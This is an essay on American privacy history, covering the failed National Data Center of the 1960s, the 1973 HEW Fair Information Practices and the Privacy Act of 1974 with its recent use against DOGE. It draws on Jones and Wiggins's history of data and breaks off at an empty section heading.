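# Matthew L. Jones and Chris Wiggins on the Privacy Fights of the 1960s and 1970s and Their Lessons for AI Regulation

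## Jones and Wiggins's history of data, and the fight over the National Data Center

In the mid-1960s, the United States government considered combining its statistical records in a computerized National Data Center. Economists had asked for it as a research tool. Members of Congress and newspaper editors feared it could become a file on every citizen, and the government never built it. The dispute began a decade of argument over databanks, the term Americans then used for large computerized stores of records, often about people. In 1973, an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed rules for anyone who kept such records. In 1974, Congress passed a Privacy Act that applied similar rules to federal agencies, but not to companies in general.

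Matthew L. Jones, a historian of science now at Princeton, and Chris Wiggins, an applied mathematician at Columbia, place these fights in a much longer history. They taught a course together at Columbia, *Data: Past, Present, and Future*, which the university describes as running from the birth of statistics in the 18th century to personalized advertising, and as teaching algorithms alongside the political disputes they came out of. Columbia's Data Science Institute reported in *DSI's Chris Wiggins Discusses the History and Ethics of Data* that Wiggins has given talks on what "future statisticians, CEOs, and senators" should know about the subject. The course grew into a book, *How Data Happened* (2023), in which they treat data as both a way to argue for what is true and a means of rearranging or defending power.

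Two of their ideas help explain the privacy fights. One is contingency, the historian's claim that an arrangement came from choices and could have been different. Jones used ChatGPT as an example in an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press, published as *A History of Data from the Age of Reason* (Hendrix, 2023). He said there was "nothing eternal" about the conditions such a system needed, which were a lax approach to privacy, companies that could bear the enormous cost, and a great deal of underpaid labor around the world.

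The other idea is a contest among state, corporate and people power. Governments can restrain companies, and companies can restrain one another, for instance by cutting a rival off from a platform. Individuals, including a company's own employees, can act without waiting for either. Wiggins called this an "unstable three-player game" and thought it might never settle. He argued that anyone who waits for just one player to act gives up whatever the other two could have done. The scheme doesn't quite fit the data center fight, because the state was on both sides, with the president's budget office against Congress. The press and many letter-writers backed Congress. Companies played little part, and historians have since emphasized their absence.

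### What the economists wanted

Social scientists of the early 1960s wanted microdata, meaning records on single households or firms rather than the totals that agencies published. Computers had made such records worth having. One reel of magnetic tape held as much as 100,000 punch cards, and a researcher could run old data again for a new purpose at little cost. Walter Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, gives the example of tax policy. Officials had once estimated the yield of a proposed tax change from aggregate tables. With a sample of 100,000 returns on tape they could recompute every return under the new law, and see who would pay more and who less. (Yorsz wrote his thesis at MIT from interviews with planners and officials. He lists no member of Congress among them, which is worth remembering where he describes the hearings.)

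The records were scattered across federal agencies in Washington. Each agency gathered data for its own publications, coded them in its own way, and often destroyed the raw material after publication. New social programs tended to bring new data offices. In 1934 the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Department of Agriculture accounted for 92 percent of federal spending on major statistical programs; by 1966 their share was 60 percent. Agencies had also promised confidentiality to the people and firms who answered their questions, so they could not freely share their data with each other. Commissions had studied the system since 1844 and repeatedly recommended centralization, mostly without result.

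### Ruggles, Dunn and Kaysen

The American Economic Association took up the problem in 1959 and passed it to the Social Science Research Council, which appointed a committee under Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale. Its members spent three years visiting agencies. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus 2013), a history that a Census Bureau author wrote from the budget office's archives, reports that they found more than 600 major data sets in 20 agencies, on roughly 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. In April 1965 the committee asked the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics, to set up a National Data Center with authority to get copies of other agencies' tapes. The center's staff would run calculations for scholars and give them the results rather than the confidential records. The committee only sketched the center, in less than two of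 its report's fifteen pages.

The Bureau of the Budget then hired Edgar Dunn, a former Commerce Department official, to review the idea. Dunn agreed about the problem but not the proposed solution. He thought storing the tapes in one building would achieve little if the agencies had classified and formatted them differently. Researchers lacked a way to link records in different files, and he believed common standards would do more to fix that than central storage. He proposed a National Data *Service* Center, which would set standards, keep a catalog, process files on request, and store only tapes of lasting value or in constant use.

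Dunn then obscured his own point with the estimates he gave. His report of late 1965 said that a full archive might run to 20,000 tapes and cost $3 million to $3.5 million over three to five years. About 9,000 of those tapes were clean enough to bring in within a year for around $260,000. The list covered tax data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 1,900 reels from Social Security and 750 reels of census housing data. Dunn later explained that he had wanted to rescue the 9,000 tapes before the agencies threw them away, and to decide afterwards which deserved keeping. But he had not made that clear in the report, and he had added that the budget office could probably pay for them out of contingency funds, without asking Congress first. To an outsider, this looked like a plan to assemble nearly half of a very large databank quietly.

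In December 1965 President Johnson announced a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen. Ruggles sat on it and, by Yorsz's account, wrote most of its report, which came out in October 1966 and went further than any earlier proposal. The group wanted all the large federal collections of economic, social and demographic data in one facility, integrated as far as feasible, under a new Director of the Federal Statistical System who would also run the Census Bureau. It disregarded Dunn's objection and another from Morris Hansen, the Census Bureau's chief statistician, who thought that matching huge files person by person was costly, error-prone and mostly unnecessary. Hansen had more practical experience of such work, although Ruggles suspected him of protecting the bureau's status.

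### Why the center had to know who was who

The planners sincerely insisted that they had no interest in individuals, but they needed to keep individuals identifiable. For example, suppose an economist wants to know what multiple of its income a family spends on a house, and whether that multiple rises with income. The tax tape has incomes and the census tape has house values.

| Household | Income (tax tape) | House value (census tape) | Multiple |
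|---|---|---|---|
| John Smith, 12 Elm Street | $10,000 | $30,000 | 3.0 |
| Mary Brown, 40 Oak Street | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 |

Here the richer household spends the larger multiple of its income on its house. Without names and addresses on the two tapes, a researcher could not tell which income belongs with which house value. Pairing them wrongly would make the richer household's multiple 1.0 and the poorer one's 6.0, reversing the finding. To pair them correctly, the researcher needs both tapes to carry the same identifier for each person: a name and address, a Social Security number, or a code to which somebody holds the key.

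The center could in principle have deleted the identifier after each match, but then nobody could have added next year's tax tape or the Social Security tape, and adding files was the whole purpose. If the identifier stayed, a clerk who could get the average multiple among all $10,000 households could also get John Smith's line from the same file. Each tape the center added would make that line longer, until it amounted to a dossier on him.

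Matching can also go wrong. As Yorsz points out, if there are two John Smiths, the computer must either drop both or pair them arbitrarily. People also move and spell their names differently on different forms. A few false matches among thousands barely change an average, but for a John Smith matched with another man's record, the information is entirely wrong. This difference explains much of the reason statisticians and congressmen failed to address each other's concerns.

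### The hearings

Congress was already investigating lie detectors, personality tests and wiretaps when it took up the plan. In June 1966 Senator Edward Long of Missouri, whose subcommittee was mainly concerned with electronic bugging, heard Dunn testify for a few hours. The main confrontation came on July 26 to 28, before a House subcommittee on invasion of privacy led by Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey.

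Gallagher told the House afterwards that he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", as officials found reasons to add more and more information about each person. He had tax, credit, health, school and police records in mind. He did not accuse the planners of plotting this. In a later speech he listed the dangers as errors in the data, distortion by faulty machines, misuse by the staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality rules. Vance Packard, a popular writer on privacy, guessed that an American Big Brother would be a "relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone seeking power.

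Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, made a more specific objection, based on the evaluations of students he often wrote for employers and graduate schools. An employer who read a bad one could telephone him about it or let the candidate reply, and ten years later nobody would look for it. A central file would still hold it then, without its context and with the authority of a computer printout. Other witnesses worried that criminal records would lose their context in the same way. A man with some speeding tickets and unpaid parking fines might appear in the center's file simply as someone with a record.

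Two computer experts, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, testified on whether technical safeguards would work. They described encryption and programs that check for a series of requests that narrows a group enough to reveal one person's data. For example, someone who requests the total income of a street, and then the total without number 12, can subtract to find the income at number 12. They said such defenses would help, but a clever programmer with access and enough time could get past any of them. Baran thought the realistic goal was to make a break-in cost more than the information was worth.

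The planners defended the center badly before the subcommittee. Raymond Bowman, the head of statistical standards at the Bureau of the Budget, said it would hold statistical records but not "intelligence" records, the statisticians' term for investigative files on named people. He could not define the difference to the members' satisfaction, and he seemed not to know about Dunn's list of 9,000 tapes. When asked why neither Ruggles nor Dunn had discussed privacy in his report, Bowman answered that statisticians took confidentiality so much for granted that "it didn't get mentioned", and apologized. Ruggles explained at length why a statistical file needs identifiers. The members came to accept that it does, and Gallagher took this as further evidence that the center was dangerous.

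The statisticians had some reason for confidence, because unauthorized disclosure of census answers was practically unknown and the law punished it. They assumed that the center would protect data as the Census Bureau did. Gallagher's subcommittee was thinking of the whole federal bureaucracy, including an IRS with a far worse record. It assumed that the center would be only as careful as the least careful agency supplying it. Neither side could prove its case about an institution that did not exist, but the planners were the ones asking for trust, and they had neither a list of the data the center would hold nor a draft of the rules. In private, Dunn wrote that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the controversy. He later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

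### How the plan died

The press was almost uniformly hostile. The *New York Times* wrote of an Orwellian nightmare and the *Wall Street Journal* of the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus". The Kaysen report appeared that October with a short annex on privacy, which Kaysen, somewhat irritated with Gallagher, had added after the hearings. In the annex, his group left the protection of privacy largely to Congress. Even the American Statistical Association, which backed the idea of a data center in principle, told the budget office that Kaysen had gone "too far, too fast". The center's only supporters in Congress were on the Joint Economic Committee.

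Papers that Kraus found in the archives show that officials kept working on the plan after the autumn of 1966, when Yorsz considers it effectively dead. In February 1967 the budget director, Charles Schultze, agreed with Gallagher that the center would house only statistical summaries and samples. This was a real concession, since the government could not look up just anyone in a sample. Later that year Bowman began to draft a bill, which never reached Congress. He wanted it to include privacy safeguards but admitted that he was unsure how to write them. In 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had fully worked out how to protect privacy, and placing any eventual center under an independent commission. By 1970 the budget office had stopped working on the center.

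The plan for a National Data Center that Congress defeated was never quite a formal proposal. The media scholar Jennifer Holt, in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, attributes it to President Johnson as part of his Great Society program. Schultze did recommend it to Johnson as an aid to planning those programs, but the archives show only a presidential task force, some consultants' reports and an unfinished bill.

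Yorsz thought that more time and better witnesses would not have changed the outcome, because people felt that centralization was an affront in itself. Dunn, looking back in 1974, believed that in a calmer setting the aims of the two sides "could have quite reasonably been dealt with". The concessions of 1967 lend Dunn's view some support, but they came after the hearings, when hardly anyone outside the budget office was still paying attention.

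### A victory, or a lost chance?

Gallagher was "frankly delighted" by the postponement. Yorsz saw the episode as a counterexample to the belief that technology advances regardless of what people want. In Yorsz's account, everyone agreed that the center would make federal statistics more efficient and that a determined intruder could break into it, and weighing the efficiency against the risk led to a political decision not to go ahead.

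Others came to doubt that the center's defeat had done much for privacy. Arthur Miller, a law professor who had campaigned against the center, wrote in 1971 that the victory was "largely a Pyrrhic one". Amelia Acker revives his verdict in *How “Archive” Became a Verb*, a 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. She observes that the 1966 hearings hardly touched the insurers, credit bureaus, polling firms and advertising agencies that were also compiling data on the population, and that the failure to build a public center left them free to do so for profit. In *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, Holt goes further, arguing that fear of the state "blinded legislators" to the danger of leaving data in private hands, and that companies became the chief custodians of Americans' personal information. Pushkin Industries, in its description of an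 episode of *The Last Archive*, the podcast begun by the historian Jill Lepore, calls the center a missed opportunity to make rules about data and privacy before the internet took off, which left corporations to make the rules themselves.

It is hard to believe that the center's defeat caused the corporate databanks. The center would have held copies of federal records for researchers. Credit bureaus and insurers collected their own files for their own reasons, and a government archive of census tapes would not have stopped them. In *When the State Chooses Not to See* (2023), the sociologists Bassney and Clemens make a more careful argument. They say that existing private capacities expanded to fill the gap left by the absence of a state system, and that the government itself has depended on privately managed data ever since.

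The argument about lost rules is stronger, but incomplete. The safeguards under discussion in 1967 and 1968, such as a confidentiality statute and an independent commission, would have governed only the center, so Congress would have had to extend them to cover credit bureaus. Acker argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that nobody could oversee federal data properly while they were scattered among agencies that did not know what they had. Ruggles had similarly told Congress in 1967 that centralizing files could sometimes protect people better. The center's defeat also did little to stop agencies from building their own databanks. By 1970 Gallagher was complaining of "slightly less ambitious versions", including an Army databank on protest groups.

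Holt's word "blinded" is too strong, at least for Gallagher. In 1967, as Kraus records, Gallagher warned that trade associations were interested in census data for profit. The next year, in an interview that Holt herself quotes, he named credit bureaus and hospitals along with police departments as keepers of small databanks that someone could one day link. But the hearings were about a government plan, which Congress could stop through public opposition, whereas restricting private files would have required a law.

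Wiggins mentioned the same imbalance to Hendrix. In the privacy debates, which he placed mostly in the 1970s, he said people did not mind companies having all the data; "They were concerned about the state". He said that much of the regulation Americans benefit from today came out of that concern, and he did not call the result a defeat. Neither he nor Jones mentioned the National Data Center in the interview, so the remark does not show which side they take in the dispute over how it ended.

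## The 1973 HEW report and the Fair Information Practices

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had more reason than most agencies to think about databanks. It ran Social Security and Medicare, helped pay for the states' welfare programs, and kept computerized files on many of the people they served. In 1972 its secretary, Elliot Richardson, convened an advisory committee to study databanks in business and government. He asked the committee what harm they could do and what safeguards and remedies people should have. He also wanted advice on the Social Security number, which schools, banks and motor vehicle departments had begun to use as a general identifier.

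The committee's report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), lists 25 members. They included Arthur Miller, the law professor who had campaigned against the National Data Center, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Others were state legislators, welfare officials, business executives, a labor representative and private citizens. Most probably felt no urgency about the subject at first, and some thought better access controls would solve the problem. They grew more worried as they heard more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organizations.

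Frances Grommers, a physician at Harvard, chaired the committee until January 1973. Her successor was Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, where Paul Baran also worked. Ware later said that as chair he had wanted "to steer toward a sense of reality" and toward solutions that would be acceptable in the real world (quoted in Nicole Ozer, *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, 2025). Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, thinks Americans lost a great deal because of this realism.

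### What computers had changed

The committee concluded that it had become much easier for computerized record-keeping to affect people than for people to affect it. An organization that had paid for a computer had a financial incentive to fill it with data. Searching a large file or sending it to somebody else had become cheap. The technicians who ran the systems rarely met the people in the files or the officials who used them.

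The National Driver Register, a federal list of people who had lost their licenses, shows how making searches easier could hurt people. Before it existed, a state had to write to every other state to check an applicant, so states usually checked only suspicious applicants. With the register, most states found it easier to submit every applicant. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which clerks cut to about 500 probable ones. Roughly three-quarters of those were correct. The other 125 or so people a day might have to prove that they had never lost a license, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them.

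Errors also spread from one organization to another. A police department might report an arrest to the FBI's computerized clearinghouse, and in some states employers and licensing boards could then see it. If a court later cleared the person arrested, the FBI had no way to make sure that everyone who had seen the arrest record learned of the outcome.

The committee was less worried than Gallagher had been about one giant file. Its members thought that almost no one outside government could merge unrelated databanks into dossiers, and that even government would find it hard. But they thought people could feel some of the effects of a national databank without anyone building one. On an Indian reservation in the Southwest, an HEW health system held records on 14,000 people. When a patient came in for any reason, the doctor could see every scheduled test the patient had missed and press the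 patient to take it. The committee admired the care this made possible, but noted that the same design could be coercive elsewhere.

### Privacy as a share in the decision

Alan Westin, an influential scholar of privacy law, had defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The committee thought this could not work for records, because the person and the organization usually both need them. A borrower, for example, cannot reasonably demand that the bank erase its record of the loan. But the committee also objected to organizations making all the decisions about records themselves, as they commonly did.

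The committee instead proposed "mutuality," the principle that a person should have a right to participate in deciding what his record contains, who sees it and what they do with it. Any recording or use outside such a procedure would be unfair unless a law specifically authorized it. The committee acknowledged that this definition could not settle in advance which data an organization may record.

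### Five rules and a credit file

The committee turned this idea into five rules, now usually called the Fair Information Practices. Credit bureaus are a useful test of the rules because Congress had already regulated the bureaus in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, and the committee compared that law with its own proposals. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan because a bureau's file shows that he lost a lawsuit over a debt.

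1. No organization may keep a record system whose existence is secret. The bureau would have to publish a notice every year describing the people and data in its files, its sources, its users, and how long it kept the data. The committee suggested newspaper advertisements for private organizations.
2. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how organizations use them. Under the 1970 law the bureau had to read the man his file, but he could not see it for himself. The bureau could also withhold medical information and the names of people its investigators had interviewed. The committee wanted him to be able to inspect and copy all of it.
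3. People must be able to prevent an organization from using information for a new purpose, or passing it on for one, without their consent. The bureau could report the man's debts to a bank that was considering his application. It could not sell his file to a political campaign looking for donors unless he explicitly agreed.
4. People must be able to correct or amend their records. If the man had actually won the lawsuit, he could demand a correction, and if the bureau disagreed, it would have to include his objection whenever it disclosed the item. The 1970 law gave him similar rights over inaccurate or incomplete entries. The committee would also have let him argue that an accurate entry was irrelevant, or that the bureau no longer needed it.
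5. Organizations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse. The bureau would have to take care that the lawsuit did not belong to another man of the same name, remove it from the computer once it was out of date, and log everyone who used the file.

The committee wanted exceptions only where a statute provided for them and some interest of society was clearly paramount, not for an organization's convenience. Police and other investigative files were the hard case because a suspect who could read his file might escape. The committee had not studied such files closely and left legislators to decide which rules should apply to them.

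### Statistical files and the Social Security number

The committee had expected to leave purely statistical files alone, assuming that they were either anonymous or legally protected. It found that many contained names and often had no legal protection.

In 1969, a prosecutor in Mercer County, New Jersey, subpoenaed the payment records of 14 families in an experiment that gave poor households extra income. He suspected the families had hidden the money from the welfare department. The researchers had promised the families strict confidentiality, but found they had no legal basis for resisting the subpoenas.

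The committee therefore asked for a federal law to shield identifiable research data from subpoena. It gave people no general right to inspect their entries in statistical files, reasoning that nobody would use those entries to make decisions about them. But it wanted outside researchers to be able to check statistics that influenced policy. One state agency had compared the earnings that welfare recipients declared with those that employers reported, and had reported apparent fraud by a substantial percentage of recipients. The committee found that the comparison could not support this conclusion, but the agency had not released properly documented data that would let others see why.

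The committee opposed anything that would turn the Social Security number into a universal identifier, a single number that labels a person in every record system. The number did not identify people reliably. More than 4.2 million people had at least two, and in 1943 employers reported 5,755 workers under a number printed on the sample card in a brand of wallet. But it was convenient, and the federal government had done much to spread its use, especially after the tax authorities adopted it in 1961. The more record systems used it, the easier it would be for anyone to link their files.

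The committee wanted Congress to give people a legal right to withhold their Social Security number unless a federal statute required it, and a remedy if somebody denied them a benefit for refusing. It also wanted to bar employers, banks and others who had to collect the number for federal purposes from using it for anything else without consent. Its members accepted that welfare administration might be less efficient without a true universal identifier, and they were willing to reopen the question once other safeguards had proved effective.

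### Lawsuits instead of licenses

The committee proposed making the five rules law through a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, with detailed requirements under each rule and civil and criminal penalties for violations. Courts could order an organization to stop a violation. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for actual losses, punitive damages and liquidated damages (a sum set in advance), and could recover their lawyers' fees if they won. These provisions addressed a problem the committee had found in existing law, where few people could afford to sue a well-defended organization unless they had suffered a large financial loss.

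Some reformers wanted a federal agency that would register or license every databank and could make compliance a condition of the license. The committee rejected this because it thought the systems were too numerous and varied, the public would not support so large an agency, and licensing would be expensive and might block useful applications. It preferred to have existing regulators, such as those for insurers and hospitals, enforce the rules in their own fields. In terms of Jones and Wiggins's three powers, the committee relied more on people power, exercised through the courts, than on a new government agency.

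The HEW committee recommended the code for all automated systems of personal data, public or private, so Wiggins's remark that people in these debates worried about the state rather than companies does not fit this committee. The actions it proposed at the end of its report were more cautious. It asked for a federal law covering federal agencies and organizations "within reach" of federal authority, without saying exactly where that reach ended, and for uniform state laws to cover everyone else. In the meantime it could only urge private organizations to adopt the rules voluntarily.

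### Did the rules displace stronger ones?

Ozer argues that the committee missed an opportunity by settling for procedural rules for handling data, such as notice, access and correction, when it could have limited what organizations collected. Such limits were already a familiar idea. Miller himself had said of some sensitive data in 1968 that "we just shouldn't collect it—period!" In 1971 a group of computer workers told the Senate that anyone who collected personal information should have to justify the need for it.

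California went further in November 1972, while the HEW committee was at work. Nearly 63 percent of its voters approved a constitutional right to privacy that applied to both government and business. Supporters wanted the amendment to stop both from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information". The HEW rules are much drier. *Data Rights in Transition* (Bosua, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) describes early data rights in general as pragmatic and less symbolically powerful than the older human rights.

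Ozer blames the change of direction partly on the War on Drugs, which strengthened the political case for surveillance, and partly on Westin and Ware. Westin had warned in 1967 that authorities would justify new surveillance in the name of social values. But in his 1972 study, *Databanks in a Free Society*, he accepted widespread data collection, proposed procedural safeguards, and attributed much of the public's fear to misunderstanding. In Ozer's account, Ware then steered the committee toward what government and industry would accept.

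The committee's report largely supports her view on collection. Its members wrote that nobody had asked them for criteria for deciding when to create a databank, and they doubted that any were "feasible or warranted". They instead gave planners a list of questions, such as whether the same purpose could be achieved without the data.

The committee knew that organizations collected too much. One state's student loan agency required applicants to give their sex and their latest grades, though its own officials called both items absolutely valueless for deciding who got a loan. The committee advised agencies to require only what was "directly and demonstrably germane" to a decision about the person. But it left this advice out of the proposed code because it thought the principle too difficult to apply uniformly. A student could have challenged the grades in his own record as irrelevant, but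 the code would not have directly prohibited the agency from asking every applicant for them.

Ozer's description is less fair to the limits on reuse. The third rule required an organization to get consent from everyone already in the file before using their data for a new purpose. This restricts what an organization may do with data, beyond requiring it to tell people. The right to withhold a Social Security number limits collection itself, although narrowly.

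The reuse rule still had two weaknesses. First, an organization wrote its own statement of purposes and could make it broad from the start. The committee tried to prevent this by holding the organization to its purposes as the individual "reasonably understood" them, but that standard would have led to many disputes in court. Second, consent means little when a person cannot realistically refuse, as when a family needs welfare. The committee called the position of welfare recipients "especially extreme", and Miller raised the unequal cost of privacy in its meetings, but the code offered no real solution. For mailing lists, the committee thought it would be enough to print a box on application forms where people could indicate whether the organization might sell their names. This looks like an early version of the checkboxes that people now click through online, which Ozer criticizes.

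Ozer's case against Westin and Ware is weaker than her case against the rules. Westin was not on the committee. Its members used his classification of records and said they shared the concerns of his 1972 study, but they rejected his earlier definition of privacy in favor of one that gave the individual less control. Ware was chair only for the last few months. Ozer acknowledges that transcripts of the final meetings are missing, so it is unclear why the committee settled on these rules. Ware's recollection is good evidence of what he wanted, but not that he persuaded the others. Miller, who had wanted outright bans on collecting some data, also saw a use for the procedures. He hoped they would be a "prophylactic structure" that kept the imbalance of power between individuals and institutions from growing, though he did not expect them to eliminate it.

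The report itself probably did not displace anything stronger, either. The committee called its safeguards a "least common denominator" and told legislators to keep any law that protected people better. As Ozer herself says, the committee meant the rules to be enforceable minimum standards for business and government, and nobody ever put them into effect that way. A company that posts a privacy notice and takes silence as agreement would have violated the 1973 code if it used old data for a new purpose. But the committee also gave later lawmakers a respectable list of principles that they could adopt without requiring organizations to collect much less data.

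## The Privacy Act of 1974 and the decision to leave companies out

Sam Ervin, a Democratic senator from North Carolina, had investigated government surveillance for years before Watergate made him famous. His Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights spent four years surveying federal databanks. It also exposed an Army program that had sent agents into churches, classrooms and public meetings to record who criticized the government. In 1974, his last year in the Senate, he and three colleagues sponsored a bill, S. 3418, to turn principles like the HEW committee's five rules into law.

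The bill originally covered every government body and private organization that kept a system of personal information. A Federal Privacy Board would have enforced it, with power to investigate violations and order organizations to stop them. The HEW committee had rejected a central regulator, so Ervin's bill was stronger on enforcement than the committee's proposals. But the bill's sponsors had not settled how much it should cover. Ervin told the Senate in June that they had introduced it "for purposes of discussion" (Congressional Record, 1974). He expected the coming hearings to produce advice on how the law should treat private databanks.

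### What Watergate contributed

In *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), Ervin's Committee on Government Operations wrote that the threats to privacy were many years older than Watergate. It described a 15-page form that pressed elderly people to report whether they had false teeth and how often they telephoned their parents. Some applicants for federal jobs had taken psychological tests with questions about their sex lives and whether they believed in the second coming of Christ. History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* likewise traces the Privacy Act to a decade of worry about computers and official snooping. Journalists often describe the Act as a response to Watergate, and almost every witness at the June hearings brought up the scandal, with its enemies lists and misuse of government files.

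Watergate helps explain the timing. Nixon resigned in August, between the hearings and the committee's report, and that autumn the House passed its own privacy bill by 352 votes to 1, according to Voteview. The scandal probably also kept attention on what officials did with records, which didn't help anyone who wanted to regulate companies.

### How companies dropped out of the bill

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the committee to cover everyone. Its representative pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies had files on 54 million people, and that a bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million. Banks were letting investigators look through customers' records and canceled checks without a subpoena and without telling the customer.

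Businesses replied that the bill would be prohibitively expensive. One credit card company warned that legal limits on the flow of information would mean "higher costs to industry and consumer". Jones and Wiggins quote this warning, according to *Ones and Zeros*, Ben Tarnoff's (2023) review of their book. Other companies argued that Congress had not studied private records enough to legislate, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already dealt with credit bureaus. Most were willing to accept a commission to study the question.

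The objection about cost had some basis, since companies would have had to track disclosures and answer requests from anyone in their files. But at least one large company had already adopted part of the idea. IBM's chairman had set out a right for employees to see their own personnel folders in 1965, according to EDP Analyzer (1975), a computing trade publication. (IBM was not selling those folders, so it had less to lose than a credit bureau did.)

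Companies also had help from people who were not lobbying for them. Elliot Richardson, who had commissioned the HEW report, agreed that the evidence on private records was thin and suggested that a federal body investigate particular industries first. Alan Westin, a consultant to the hearings, warned of the "impracticality and dangers" of trying to regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind. He preferred a national commission that would press companies to adopt voluntary codes.

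The committee largely followed this advice. It said it lacked the time and investigative resources to draft rules for business, and limited the bill to federal agencies and some systems that others ran under federal grants or contracts. It also replaced the board with a commission that could investigate but not give orders, because it did not want the new body to begin in "an adversarial posture" and expected industry to cooperate.

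The final law left out even this commission. Senator Muskie (1974), a cosponsor, acknowledged on the Senate floor that the administration objected to it. With the session about to end, Congress skipped the usual conference committee, and committee staff wrote a compromise between the House and Senate bills. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes the law as passed "in great haste". It became law on December 31, 1974, although agencies had until the following September to comply.

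| | Ervin's bill as introduced | Senate committee's version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose records | All government bodies and private organizations | Federal agencies and some federally funded systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them |
| New federal body | A board that could order violators to stop | A commission that could investigate and report | A temporary commission to study the issues |

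Tarnoff, summarizing the book, writes that Congress narrowed the bill under pressure from business. That is true but incomplete, because Richardson and Westin also gave the committee respectable reasons to do what business wanted. Congress was also partly responsible for the lack of evidence about companies. Other committees had already held hearings on credit reporting, bank records and insurance databanks, and Ervin's committee cited them in support of its bill. But Ervin's committee had nothing comparable on companies to his four-year survey of federal agencies.

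### What the Act requires, and what it lets through

The Act requires federal agencies to publish descriptions of their systems of records and let people see and correct their own files. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose the law gives it. The HEW committee had thought such a rule too difficult to apply uniformly, but Ervin's committee insisted on it, writing that it was not enough to "pit the individual against government" with only a right to inspect his file and go to court if he could afford to.

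Agencies also may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as freedom of speech and religion, unless a statute or the person allows it, or the records are relevant to authorized law enforcement. This rule has had some effect. Officials in the George W. Bush administration searched the internet for information about job applicants and wrote down what they found. The government paid more than $500,000 in damages and lawyers' fees in the resulting case, according to Salem Press.

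The central rule is that an agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The rule has a dozen exceptions. For example, an agency that holds a woman's claim for disability benefits cannot show the file to her landlord unless she agrees. But the agency's own employees may read it if they need it for their work, and a police force may get it if its head asks in writing. The agency may also send the file elsewhere for a "routine use", meaning a use that it has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the data. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, so this exception can be very broad.

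Law enforcement agencies can exempt whole systems from many of the Act's requirements. The law professor Danielle Citron notes in *A More Perfect Privacy* (2024) that the FBI exempted its National Crime Information Center from the accuracy rule in 2003. The HEW committee had specifically worried about the FBI passing on uncorrected arrest records.

The remedies are even weaker. The Senate committee's version would have let any aggrieved person ask a court to stop a violation. Under the final Act, a court can order an agency to show people their records or correct them. For most other violations, an individual can only seek damages, and only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The House had voted down punitive damages.

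The Supreme Court narrowed the remedy further in *Doe v. Chao* (2004). The Labor Department had put the Social Security numbers of people claiming black lung benefits on hearing notices that went to other claimants, employers and lawyers. The Court held that a claimant could not collect even the Act's $1,000 minimum without proving actual damages. Dongsheng Zang cites the case in *The Privacy Act of 1974* (2024) as an example of how courts have undercut the law.

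### The Act against DOGE

In early 2025 the Trump administration gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, access to personal records at several agencies. Unions and other groups sued, and much of the argument was about whether DOGE's staff needed the records for their work. Because the Privacy Act offers no general way to stop an unlawful disclosure, the plaintiffs also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action.

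In March 2025, a judge in Maryland blocked DOGE's access to data at the Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), finding that the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed it. An appeals panel suspended her order within weeks (Fortune, 2025) and ruled for the government again in August. Judge Robert King dissented, calling the access "sudden, unfettered, unprecedented, and apparently unnecessary" (quoted in Education Week, 2025). In April 2026, the full appeals court refused to rehear the case (Harrison, 2026).

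Another Maryland judge restricted DOGE at the Social Security Administration in April 2025, though her order let trained and vetted staff see anonymized data, according to MeriTalk. The Supreme Court suspended the order that June. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reported that a divided appeals court threw it out in April 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief. Three months earlier, the government had conceded that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed data at the agency, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026).

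The plaintiffs in New York did better. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that OPM had broken the law by disclosing millions of federal employees' records to DOGE, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on the plaintiffs' side. The judge has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want the deletion of any copies that DOGE's staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). But the Act does not explicitly require anyone to delete data that an agency shared illegally, a gap that the Center for American Progress wants Congress to close.

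The Act does bind the government, but enforcing it in court is slow. The New York ruling came more than a year and a half after DOGE gained access, and people with copies of the records had plenty of time to use them. The board Ervin originally proposed could have ordered an agency to stop without waiting for a trial, although a president determined to open the files might have tried to replace its members.

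### Records in other people's hands

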